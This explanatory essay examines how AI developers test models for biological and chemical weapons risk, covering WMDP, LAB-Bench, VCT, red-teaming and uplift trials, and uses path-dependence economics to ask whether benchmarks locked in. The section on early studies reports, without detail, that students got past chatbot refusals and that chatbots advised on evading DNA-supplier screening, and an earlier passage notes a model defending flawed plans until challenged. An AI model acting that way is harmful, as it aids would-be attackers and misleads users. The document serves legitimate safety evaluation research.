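# Path dependence and lock-in of published benchmarks in AI biosecurity testing

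## How AI models are tested for biological and chemical weapons risk

Companies that build large language models test them, usually before release, for the ability to help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They report the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model and describes its capabilities, tests and safeguards. They also use the results to make decisions under their safety policies, which twelve developers had published by April 2026. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the if-then commitments these policies share, under which a company adds safeguards or restricts access if a model passes a stated capability threshold. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets one such threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and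 deploy a weapon with catastrophic potential.

Nobody can safely test in full whether an AI model can help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons, because the direct test would be to let them try. Developers therefore rely on substitutes, and since 2024 the most common has been a published set of questions. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight developers' model reports for the research group Epoch AI. Automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three published sets that appeared most often were the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

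Tests that are easy to rerun became the default, possibly because they were the best evidence available, because they were the cheapest, or because they came first and later work built on them. Which explanation is right depends partly on what each kind of test can establish.

### Four kinds of evidence

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | Who can check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of questions or tasks, with an answer key | A score, usually a percentage | Anyone with the questions and access to the model |
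| Expert red-teaming | Specialists and many hours of conversation with the model | Ratings and written judgements | People with the transcripts or the same version of the model |
| Uplift trial | People with the model, people without it, and a common task | A difference in performance between the groups | Readers can check a published design; a repeat needs new participants |
| Closed evaluation | Tasks that the developer or a contractor keeps private | A score or a verdict | The developer and its partners |

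The table groups tests by method except in the last row, closed evaluations, which are defined by secrecy and so overlap with the other rows. For example, a private question set is both a benchmark and a closed evaluation.

Running a benchmark takes little more than software. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the procedure for the chemistry part of WMDP. The program gives the model a short task description, a question, four options labelled A to D and the cue "Answer:", then takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest likelihood. It repeats this for 408 questions and reports the share answered correctly. The model never has to hold a conversation, explain anything or make a plan. The great advantage of benchmarks is that they make models easy to compare. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores for its model, CWM, of 78.1% on the biology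 questions and 64.6% on the chemistry questions, compared with 86.4% and 76.5% for the open model Llama 4 Maverick. It concludes that CWM is on par with or below similar open models. This comparison works only because all the models answered the same questions. Ho and Berg regard benchmarks as the only kind of evaluation that allows easy numerical comparison across companies and over time.

In red-teaming, specialists judge a model's output instead of scoring it against an answer key. For Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, Anthropic had experts develop catastrophic scenarios with a version of the model that lacked its safeguards, then rate the result on two scales. Uplift ranged from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that only a world-leading expert could offer). Feasibility ranged from 0 (fundamental errors across several steps) to 3 (a credible pathway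 from start to finish). The biologists' median uplift score was 2, defined as saving an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.

The panel is too small to show how much of that spread comes from the model and how much from the chemists. But the reviewers also found problems that no multiple-choice test would reveal. They recorded scaling errors of an order of magnitude and noticed that the model defended optimistic plans until someone challenged it. Users caught the errors if they knew how to challenge the model, and otherwise carried them forward. This kind of testing takes considerable labour. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, three of its scientists spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the model, in addition to running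 automated tests.

An uplift trial measures how well people perform a task with and without help from an AI model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one run by Anthropic, in which groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic later ran a trial in virology. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, mean scores in that trial ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with the model working as an agent. Participants with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical failures on average, against 6.6 with an older model.

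Such numbers reflect whether a person knows what to ask and can use the reply, which a benchmark does not measure. As Zhang points out, they also depend heavily on who takes part, how much time participants have and which task they get. These participants wrote plans, and only a wet-lab trial, in which people do physical laboratory work, can test hands-on skill.

Closed evaluations are harder to describe because outsiders often have only a published description to work from. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports scores of 0.802 and 0.872 on two long virology tasks, where a score above 0.80 counts as notable. According to the card, which also identifies who helped develop the tasks, they cover the end-to-end design of a pathogen acquisition process. Outsiders cannot see the tasks, so they cannot judge how hard it is to reach 0.80.

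This secrecy is reasonable in two ways, because the material could help an attacker and a model cannot have memorised unpublished answers. Ho and Berg accept the first reason but doubt that it explains everything. In the acquisition trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic defined its threshold as a multiple of an internet baseline of 25%. A fivefold uplift would then mean a score of 125%, but the card did not give the range of possible scores, which would not help a terrorist. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent model reports with the STREAM reporting framework and found that all of them were weak in reporting sample test material and the conditions under which developers drew out a model's best performance. Ho and Berg would place more trust in outside evaluators because developers also have a commercial interest in results that call for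 no extra safeguards.

### WMDP

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presented the oldest of the three sets, created by a consortium that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI convened. The set has 3,668 four-option questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 408 chemistry and 1,987 cybersecurity. (The Center for AI Safety's announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives an early count of 4,157; the conference version of the paper gives 3,668.) The consortium released the set to give researchers outside the large companies a common test.

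Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. They first drew up threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take, and then wrote questions about the knowledge those steps require. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. A harmless question in the same format would be "Which part of a cell produces most of its chemical energy, the nucleus, the mitochondria, the ribosomes or the membrane?" The real questions are more specialised, but they also test recall.

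The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark tests proxies for hazardous knowledge because a public list of the most dangerous facts would itself be dangerous. Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three bands: general science that a model should keep, hazardous detail that nobody should publish, and, between them, precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous detail. WMDP draws on the middle band. The team immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more specialists reviewed every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the set against US export controls.

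The filtering also made it possible to test the public questions as a proxy. The team had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and kept them as a private set. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, reached similar accuracy on the private and public questions. This is decent evidence that the public set tracks more dangerous knowledge of the same kind, but it supports little beyond that, since it rests on two models and on questions written through the same process.

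WMDP had a second purpose from the start, as a test bed for "unlearning", the removal of selected knowledge from a trained model. An unlearning method alters the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text and holds that activity steady on ordinary text. If it works, the WMDP score falls towards the 25% that guessing would give while scores on general tests stay up. In the early edition of the paper, with a method named CUT, Zephyr-7B dropped from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and only from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The cut was less clean than those averages suggest, because the model lost much of its introductory virology too. (The conference version presents a method named RMU.)

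Experiments on deleting facts from a model need a score that a program can compute repeatedly using few resources, and four-option questions provide one. Ho and Berg suggest that this purpose may explain why so many WMDP questions read to them like a science quiz. The format is less suited to judging what an amateur could do with those facts.

### LAB-Bench

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, released LAB-Bench in 2024 to measure whether a model would make a useful research assistant in biology. According to Zhang, it has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions. Risk reports use only parts of it, of which Ho and Berg list four: ProtocolQA on laboratory protocols, SeqQA on DNA and protein sequences, Cloning Scenarios on planning molecular cloning work, and FigQA on reading scientific figures.

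ProtocolQA comes closest to practical work. Its questions use published protocols with planted errors, and the model must find what went wrong. A similar question could be based on a school experiment, extracting DNA from strawberries, which calls for ice-cold alcohol. The altered instructions would say warm alcohol, and the model would be told that hardly any DNA appeared and asked which step to correct.

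Ho and Berg object that it is unclear how well planted errors resemble the ones people make at the bench, where the trouble may be a contaminated reagent or an unsteady hand, and that an attacker could simply look up the correct protocol. The second objection is stronger for weapons risk, though a model might still help someone who has the right protocol and fails anyway. Neither is a fault in LAB-Bench as a measure of research assistance. They became a problem when developers started using it in risk reports, alongside much more demanding evidence. The contents list of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has a LAB-Bench subset in the same section as an uplift trial and expert red-teaming.

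### VCT

SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, with misuse in mind. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many with an image. SecureBio says the test covers virus isolation, genetic manipulation, tissue culture and troubleshooting, focusing on methods that have both peaceful and harmful uses. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. The questions are meant to test tacit knowledge, which people mostly learn by doing the work and seldom write down.

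The answer format is stricter than WMDP's because a model must select all the correct statements from a list. A harmless example might show a photograph of bread dough that has not risen, describe what the baker did, and offer five statements about the likely cause, two or three of them true. Selecting only one of the true statements earns no credit. With five statements, random guessing finds the exact combination about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on a four-option question.

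In the best-known VCT result, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-specialties. That is well above chance on VCT, although it would be below chance on WMDP, and it shows how hard the questions are. The experts usually answered only part of the set, so comparing them with a model that answers everything is imprecise. Even so, recent models score far above the expert average. SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, higher than every expert who had taken the test, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for OpenAI's next flagship model.

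Ho and Berg judge VCT substantially more informative about real risk than the other two sets because it tests practical knowledge relevant to work with animal viruses. That ranking seems right, but VCT is still a written test, in which someone else has already noticed the problem, photographed it and listed the possible explanations.

### Open questions and withheld questions

All three sets are published in the sense that a paper explains what they measure and how, but outsiders can get questions from only two of them. WMDP can be downloaded, and Inspect Evals' *WMDP* packages its full 3,668 questions as a standard test that anyone can install and run on a model of their choice. FutureHouse has also put LAB-Bench questions online. VCT's questions are not public. SecureBio runs the test itself, and developers obtain it through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. *Biological weapons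 development*, on the dangerous-capability tracking site TakeOverBench, quotes Anthropic's description of VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum".

Publishing a benchmark's questions lets a sceptic repeat a developer's measurement, but copies can end up in later models' training data, and a high score may then reflect memory of the test. Withholding the questions lowers that risk, but fewer people can then catch a mistake. In 2026 Anthropic changed its version of VCT to support newer models' extended reasoning settings, and stated that the new version maintains parity with the old. A university researcher without the VCT questions could not check that statement, though another laboratory that has them could. The same researcher could rerun WMDP, whose questions are public, in an afternoon.

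If large developers adopted VCT even though its questions were withheld, free downloading cannot be the only reason published tests became common.

### Rule-out evidence

Developers have used these tests mainly to rule danger out. Rule-out evidence is a result, usually a low score, that supports the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The reasoning assumes that what the test measures is necessary for causing harm. Making a pathogen takes knowledge of virology, for example, so a model that fails basic virology questions can offer little help. A high score does not establish that a model is dangerous, because what the test measures may not be sufficient. Li and colleagues designed WMDP on the premise that a low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge for misuse, while a high-scoring one may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.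 Ho and Berg call a high score "highly ambiguous".

A low score suggests that a model lacks dangerous knowledge only if the questions cover the knowledge that matters and the model tried to answer them. On a SecureBio test about work with high-concern human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but outscored GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. Counting the refusals as wrong answers would have understated what the model knew. For this reason, developers often test versions without safeguards, and SecureBio corrects its scores for refusals.

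David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, seems to put the asymmetry the other way round. In a statement to the Canadian House of Commons that Zhang quotes, he said that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The two positions concern different kinds of test. A red-teamer who obtains a working plan has demonstrated the danger, while a failure to obtain one proves little, since someone else might succeed. On a knowledge test, even a high score doesn't prove danger. Low scores are most reassuring when a model is plainly weak, but they remain open to Krueger's doubt about whether the testers looked in the right place.

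The testing of Claude Opus 5 shows how little a high benchmark score can establish about a model's risk. Anthropic did not expect the model to exceed Claude Mythos 5, so it ran only automated tests, with no red-teaming or uplift trial. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on VCT, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5. Anthropic still judged Opus 5 less capable of developing novel weapons, partly because of an experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and carry out a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts, delivering 17 unranked designs in one and none in the other. Three runs are weak evidence for any ranking, but they tested sustained work, which VCT does not measure.

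Tests also become less useful for ruling out risk as models improve. Anthropic treats a VCT score as notable once it reaches the experts' 22.1%, and its 2026 models score more than twice that, so the test can no longer support a claim that these models lack the knowledge. In 2025, Anthropic adopted stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out the risk they were meant to address. The contents list of the *Claude 4 1 System Card*, for the successor model, still has a section of "rule-out evaluations" for the next threshold. In February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic warned that ruling out that threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible".

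## What lock-in and crowding out mean, and what would show them

Anthropic still reports VCT scores, although its models have long scored too high for the results to be reassuring. This might be lock-in, or Anthropic might keep reporting them because VCT takes little effort to run and still lets readers compare models.

Lock-in occurs when an option stays in use because switching is hard or expensive, even if another option would now work better. Crowding out occurs when one activity reduces another by taking money, staff, time or attention that the other would have had. Either can happen without the other. For example, developers might find a benchmark hard to drop but still run every other kind of test. A benchmark might also draw money away from laboratory trials for two years and then fall out of use.

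### The keyboard

Economists developed the idea of lock-in in the 1980s as part of a wider argument about path dependence. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on its outcome. His example was the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter by trial and error so that its typebars would clash less often, and E. Remington and Sons took over production in 1873. The layout was still far from dominant at the start of the 1880s, when David put the number of QWERTY machines in the United States at not much above 5,000. Rival designs soon did away with the typebars that had prompted the layout. One competing keyboard, the "Ideal", had a home row of ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet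 between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

David's explanation starts with touch typing, which used Remington's QWERTY layout from the beginning, in the late 1880s. Three conditions then kept the layout in place. The first, which he called technical interrelatedness, was that a typewriter was of little use without a typist who knew its keys. The second was economies of scale. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn the layout, which in turn gave offices more reason to buy the machines. The third was that the investment in training was hard to reverse. Retraining typists cost more than changing a machine's keys, so manufacturers adapted to the typists.

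Possible counterparts in AI testing to a typist's training include software written around a particular question set, safety thresholds stated as a score on it, and years of past results that a new test could not extend. Whether these discourage switching as much as a typist's training does is an empirical question.

### Arthur's model

W. Brian Arthur gave the idea a mathematical form, in a working paper, Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and then in a journal article, Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Two technologies, A and B, are available. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks one technology and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each also gains something from every earlier adopter of the technology they pick. For a person who prefers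 B, the payoffs are:

- from A: a + r·nA
- from B: b + r·nB

Here a and b are what the two options would be worth to that person if nobody else used them, so b is larger than a. The numbers of earlier adopters are nA and nB, and r is the value that each earlier adopter adds. The person chooses A if a + r·nA is greater than b + r·nB. Rearranging gives the condition

nA − nB > (b − a)/r

which *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a later restatement, describes as a point of no return. Suppose that b − a is 6 and r is 2. The threshold is then 3. If A leads by exactly three adopters, its lead is worth 6 and the person is indifferent. If A leads by four, the lead is worth 8, which outweighs the preference for B. From then on people of both types choose A, each choice lengthens the lead, and B never gains another adopter.

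Which technology reaches its lock-in threshold depends on the order in which people arrive. If people who prefer A have the mirror-image payoffs, and anyone who is indifferent follows their own taste, each technology starts with an even chance of taking the whole market. If the first two arrivals prefer A, A's chance rises to three in four, because it now needs a net gain of only two more adopters to reach its threshold, while B needs six. After lock-in, small incentives have no effect. With A ahead by ten, a person who prefers B is 14 better off choosing A, so a subsidy of 5 or 10 for choosing B would not change any decisions.

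Suppose A is a published question set and B is an uplift trial. A developer values the trial at 6 more than the question set, after allowing for its cost. Each earlier use of a method makes it worth 2 more to the next developer, because there are more results to compare with, more tools to borrow and more readers who know how to interpret the results. Once question sets have been used four more times than trials, this developer uses one too, even though it still believes a trial is the better test.

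Someone who looked at the field later would see every developer using question sets. They would see the same thing if r were zero and every developer had preferred question sets from the start for their quality or price. A benchmark's popularity is therefore not evidence of lock-in. The evidence has to come from the size of r, the order of events, or what developers do when something better appears.

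In the version above, neither technology is better for everyone, but Arthur also considered a case in which all adopters have the same payoffs and the market still settles on the worse technology. *Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of the debate, reproduces the numbers. Technology A's payoff is 10 for its first adopter and rises by 1 for every ten adoptions. Technology B's payoff starts at 4 but rises by 3 for every ten. After thirty adoptions the two payoffs would be equal, and after ninety B's would be 31 and A's 19. But each newcomer compares the current payoffs and chooses A, so B never gets the adoptions it needs to improve.

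This second version is closer to the worry about AI biosecurity testing. A question set gives a usable score the first time anyone runs it. Trials may improve more with practice, as teams learn how to recruit participants, choose tasks and grade the results. If researchers seldom run trials, they would not find out whether this is true.

### Was QWERTY a mistake?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked both the keyboard story and the theory that David and Arthur had built around it. David had cited wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a rival layout, the Dvorak Simplified Keyboard, paid for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak.

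"Typing Errors" (*Reason*, 1996) describes the Navy report more fully. After 83 hours of practice, 14 typists on Dvorak machines had raised their speed by 75%, while 18 typists who retrained on QWERTY gained 28%. But the Dvorak figure compares the first test with the last, while the QWERTY figure compares the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies. According to a professor who later ran keyboard tests for the US government, Dvorak conducted the experiment himself.

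This refutes the claim that a vastly better keyboard lost. David's account of how QWERTY won remains largely intact because, as Puffert points out, Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the role of typing instruction. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and electronic search experiments to examine the keyboard's origins and found strong support for the view that its development was path-dependent. Estimates in Puffert's survey of how much worse QWERTY is range from 2% to about 10%, and retraining would not pay for itself. The keyboard is therefore decent evidence that early events can determine which product wins, but poor evidence that the winner will be much worse than the alternatives. Laboratory experiments published by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan in 2009, quoted in *Battle of the Keys* (2021) on the history blog Jane Takes On History, found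 no case of a market staying with an inferior product.

### Three degrees of path dependence

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) distinguishes three degrees of path dependence, and this distinction is the more lasting part of the critique.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice persists but does no harm, as when two question sets are equally good and everyone uses the one that happened to get ahead. In second-degree path dependence, the choice proves worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that when they made it. This would be the case if developers had adopted question sets in good faith in 2024 and learned only later that the scores poorly predicted what people can do in a laboratory.

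Only third-degree path dependence is a remediable error. It occurs when people end up with a worse outcome even though a better one was feasible, someone knew or could have known about it, and its benefits exceeded the full cost of reaching it. A choice that was reasonable in 2024 could also become a remediable error by 2026 if a better option came to light, switching would repay its cost, and nobody switched.

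Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree cases are rare, because anyone who knows of a better option can profit by moving others to it. For example, the owner of technology B in Arthur's second example could sell it below cost to early adopters and recover the money once it had improved. Arthur's model excludes this because nobody in it owns or promotes either technology. Puffert replies that David and Arthur were mostly concerned with situations where people lack foresight, and that an outcome can be costly and worth explaining even if no one could have avoided it.

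Profit provides little incentive to replace an inferior safety test with a better one. A more accurate test of weapons risk mainly benefits the public, which does not buy tests, and a developer that pays for one may get a result that delays its product. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims of inferior lock-in in private markets, but added that less is known about nonmarket settings.

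Regulation contributed heavily to Puffert's strongest example of an inefficient outcome. British railways carried coal in small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Collieries owned many of the wagons, and the railways had to either carry them at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. Those rules had made sense in the mid-nineteenth century, when they protected wagon owners from the railways. According to the historian Scott, whom Puffert cites, larger wagons under railway control would have saved about 56% of operating costs. But the railways could not get most of that saving until a large share of the wagons had been replaced, and the small wagons survived until the government nationalised coal and the railways after the Second World War. Even this may not be a third-degree case, since Scott did not estimate what it would have cost to change the rules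 sooner.

### Where the model fits AI testing badly

In Arthur's model, each adopter chooses once and keeps that choice. His 1983 paper treats technologies as competing only if adopting one tends to displace or preclude the other. A typist can hardly learn two keyboard layouts for everyday use, but a developer can run several tests on the same AI model. Anthropic, for example, combined question sets, a trial and red-teaming for Claude Opus 4.5. Because choosing one test does not exclude the others, Arthur's conclusion that one option takes the whole market does not carry over to biosecurity testing.

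Benchmarks can crowd out other tests only if both need the same scarce resource. Specialists' time is a more likely candidate than computing time, because a multiple-choice test uses so little computing. A virologist who spends a month writing and checking questions cannot spend the same month supervising a trial, and few people are qualified to do either. The weeks between finishing a model and releasing it are also limited, but a test that takes an afternoon uses little of that time.

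Benchmarks might instead crowd out trials by satisfying the demand for evidence. If managers, regulators and journalists accept a benchmark score as sufficient, a developer has less reason to pay for a trial, even when it has the money and staff. This is the most plausible route, but also the hardest to document, because its only effect is that some trials are not run. Benchmarks could also lead to more trials, because a high score on a cheap test can persuade a developer that a model needs a more expensive one.

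The other weak point is r, the value that each earlier user adds, which Arthur assumes to be positive in the case that produces lock-in. There is good reason to expect this for benchmarks, because each earlier user adds a score that later users can compare with their own. But a public benchmark also becomes less useful as its questions leak into training data. If this effect is strong enough, r becomes negative, and Arthur found that adopters then switch to whichever option has fallen behind, so the two share the market. He also found that both can survive if the gains from adoption level off. So someone has to demonstrate increasing returns for benchmarks before concluding that a popular one is hard to displace.

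The number of adopters also matters. Arthur assumes an endless line of adopters who neither look ahead nor talk to each other, whereas only twelve developers had published safety policies by April 2026. With so few developers, a test that leads its rival by four adopters leads by a third of the field. The larger developers meet in the Frontier Model Forum and could agree there to change tests together, which makes coordination much easier than it was for thousands of typists and offices.

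### Benchmark reuse in machine learning

Machine learning had relied on shared benchmarks for years before anyone used them to assess weapons risk, so its history gives some idea of how much reuse to expect. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch and colleagues studied which datasets researchers used between 2015 and 2020. Researchers working on the same task concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets over time. They also made heavy use of datasets created for other tasks. Across the field, datasets from a few elite institutions accounted for much of the use.

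The borrowing resembles developers' use of LAB-Bench in risk reports. Arthur's model predicts concentration on a few datasets, but a field would also converge if some datasets were better, or if researchers needed common ones to compare their methods. The study also covers a period before the current generation of language models.

Later work shows more turnover among benchmarks. *Mapping Global Dynamics of Benchmark Creation and Saturation in Artificial Intelligence* (Ott et al., 2022) covered 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Many never came into wide use, and a large share soon approached saturation, where scores are too high to distinguish between models. Popular benchmarks could also be replaced quickly. GLUE, a set of language tasks released in 2018, had a harder successor, SuperGLUE, by 2019 because models had already outscored non-expert humans.

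When SuperGLUE replaced GLUE, researchers changed benchmarks but kept the same way of testing, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. The same could happen in biosecurity if VCT replaced WMDP and a harder question set then replaced VCT. Rapid turnover of benchmarks is therefore evidence against lock-in of a particular benchmark, but not against lock-in of the question-and-answer format, which is a separate claim.

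### Four tests of the record

A benchmark can be widely used because of its merit, its low cost, lock-in or crowding out. Four questions about the record help to tell these causes apart.

**Did the more expensive methods come first and then decline?** Benchmarks can only have crowded out trials and expert red-teaming that developers were already running or would otherwise have started. A decline in these methods after question sets spread would be consistent with crowding out, but falling budgets could also cause it. If the methods arrived later or grew at the same time, the case for crowding out is much weaker, because it depends on the claim that they would have grown faster without benchmarks. Absolute numbers matter more than shares. If a developer runs two trials and two question sets and then adds eight question sets, trials fall from one-half of its tests to one-sixth, even though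 it hasn't dropped any. The shares of question sets that Ho and Berg calculated therefore cannot establish crowding out.

One possible sign of crowding out is that developers who use benchmarks heavily do less of other kinds of testing. Comparing companies could hide this trade-off, because the richest can afford more of every method. Following one developer from model to model is more informative. Even then, a trial may be missing for another reason, such as Anthropic's expectation that Claude Opus 5 would not exceed Mythos 5. A missing trial counts as crowding out only if the developer would have run it had there been no benchmark to rely on instead.

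**Do users stay after better measures exist?** This comes closest to the definition of lock-in, but staying counts only if the better measure is available to the developer at a price it could reasonably pay and the old score still affects decisions. A developer that stays because it cannot afford the better measure is responding to cost. A company that spends an afternoon on WMDP and then bases its safeguards on a trial is not locked in to WMDP. New developers are especially useful to watch because they have no past scores to preserve and no testing software to rewrite. If they choose the same benchmark as everyone else, their own past use of it cannot be the reason, which leaves its quality, its price or the number of others who use it.

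**Do rules fix the format?** A law, technical standard or company policy might name a particular question set, or require a kind of result that only a question set can supply. Such a rule could keep the format in place even if no developer benefited from others using it, much as the compensation rules protected Britain's coal wagons. A rule that requires a risk assessment but lets the developer choose the method would do little to keep the format in place. A rule written after a benchmark became common cannot explain how it became common, though it can make the benchmark harder to abandon.

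## How published question sets followed the first studies with people

Published question sets came after the first studies with people, so they did not become the default in biosecurity testing by arriving first. By the time the Center for AI Safety and its partners released the WMDP question set in March 2024, at least four groups had tested what people could get from a chatbot. Two of those groups had also compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet.

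### A classroom exercise and a red team

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the early tests, an hour-long exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four students and instructors without scientific training tested whether chatbots, including GPT-4, would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within the hour, the chatbots had named four potential pandemic pathogens, outlined how scientists make viruses from synthetic DNA, and advised on avoiding the checks that some DNA suppliers run on their customers.

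Refusals were only a minor obstacle. Two groups got past them with tricks they found online. The third presented its questions as worry about laboratory accidents and received no refusals.

Every group could use both chatbots and a search engine, so the exercise could not show how much the students would have found with a search engine alone. Soice and colleagues said this was a qualitative exercise without repeated prompts or detailed records, but they still concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as someone credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. An hour of conversation cannot support this conclusion, because nobody in the class had to make anything, and the chatbots overlooked an important requirement for producing one of the four viruses.

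In recommendations that anticipated later work, the team also called for outside specialists to test new models before release and for developers to remove the most dangerous publications from training data. By a preliminary estimate, removing less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all of the risk.

Anthropic relied on specialists instead of students. *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months in 2023. The experts learned to get past the model's refusals and judged its answers, using a secure interface without the monitoring used on Anthropic's public products. They found that models at the time could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. Anthropic also developed quantitative tests of its models during the project, so at least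 one company was measuring biological capability in-house before any of the three published sets existed.

Both projects showed that chatbots could produce worrying material, but did not measure whether it would help an attacker more than a library or a search engine would. In January 2024, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* identified only one earlier study that had made such a comparison.

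### Two comparisons with the internet

That study came from RAND, an American policy research organisation. The preliminary report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023), found that models could generate concerning text but left the effect on a real operation to future research. RAND announced the final results in a newsletter of 25 January 2024, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*

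For the final study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) recruited researchers to play attackers in four scenarios, one about a doomsday cult. The main experiment used twelve teams of three. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two others also had one of two models that RAND did not name. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to write a plan of attack.

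Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, then scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The biologists judged its biological feasibility, b, and the security specialists its operational feasibility, o. RAND combined the two into a viability score, the geometric mean:

viability = √(b × o)

The geometric mean penalises a plan that is strong in either biology or operations but weak in the other, which makes sense because an attack needs both. One team scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology. Its viability score was 2.37, compared with the 2.88 that a simple average would have given.

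Plans from teams with only the internet scored 3.52 on average, and plans from teams that also had a model scored 3.30. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and no plan scored in the range that RAND called satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the language models of summer 2023 could not help with planning a biological attack.

With four teams on one side and eight on the other, the experiment could have missed a real effect. RAND's figures imply a 95% confidence interval running from roughly 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. Differences between teams also mattered more than access to a model. Two extra teams with little experience of biology or language models had a model and still produced the worst and third-worst plans. Another extra team, skilled at getting round safeguards, produced the best, at 5.24, although its members owed their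 biology score mainly to careful reading of published papers. (Fewer experts scored that plan, and it skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other scores by about half a point on average.)

Refusals also make the result harder to interpret. One of the models declined so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. The other answered more readily, but it gave information in small pieces that the teams then had to check. A null result under these conditions is stronger evidence about the products available in 2023, including their safeguards, than about the information the models contained.

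RAND was less careful in its publicity than in its research. According to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the final report was accompanied by the conclusion that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Mouton and colleagues had tested two models only on planning, and stated that they had not measured how far those models were from being useful.

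OpenAI published its own trial on 31 January, six days after RAND's newsletter. It had recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from choosing an agent to releasing it. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks, and its graders did not know who had used the model.

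GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Average completeness scores rose by 0.82 and 0.41. The model didn't save time or make the tasks feel easier. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made, a standard precaution because running many tests produces some differences by chance. OpenAI noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had examined only that measure. It described the result as at most a mild uplift, too small to be conclusive.

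To reduce refusals, OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version and spent a fair amount of time trying to work around its safeguards. An automated search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The experts' larger gain may therefore come from their knowledge, the less restricted model, or both, and the two effects can't be separated with this study design.

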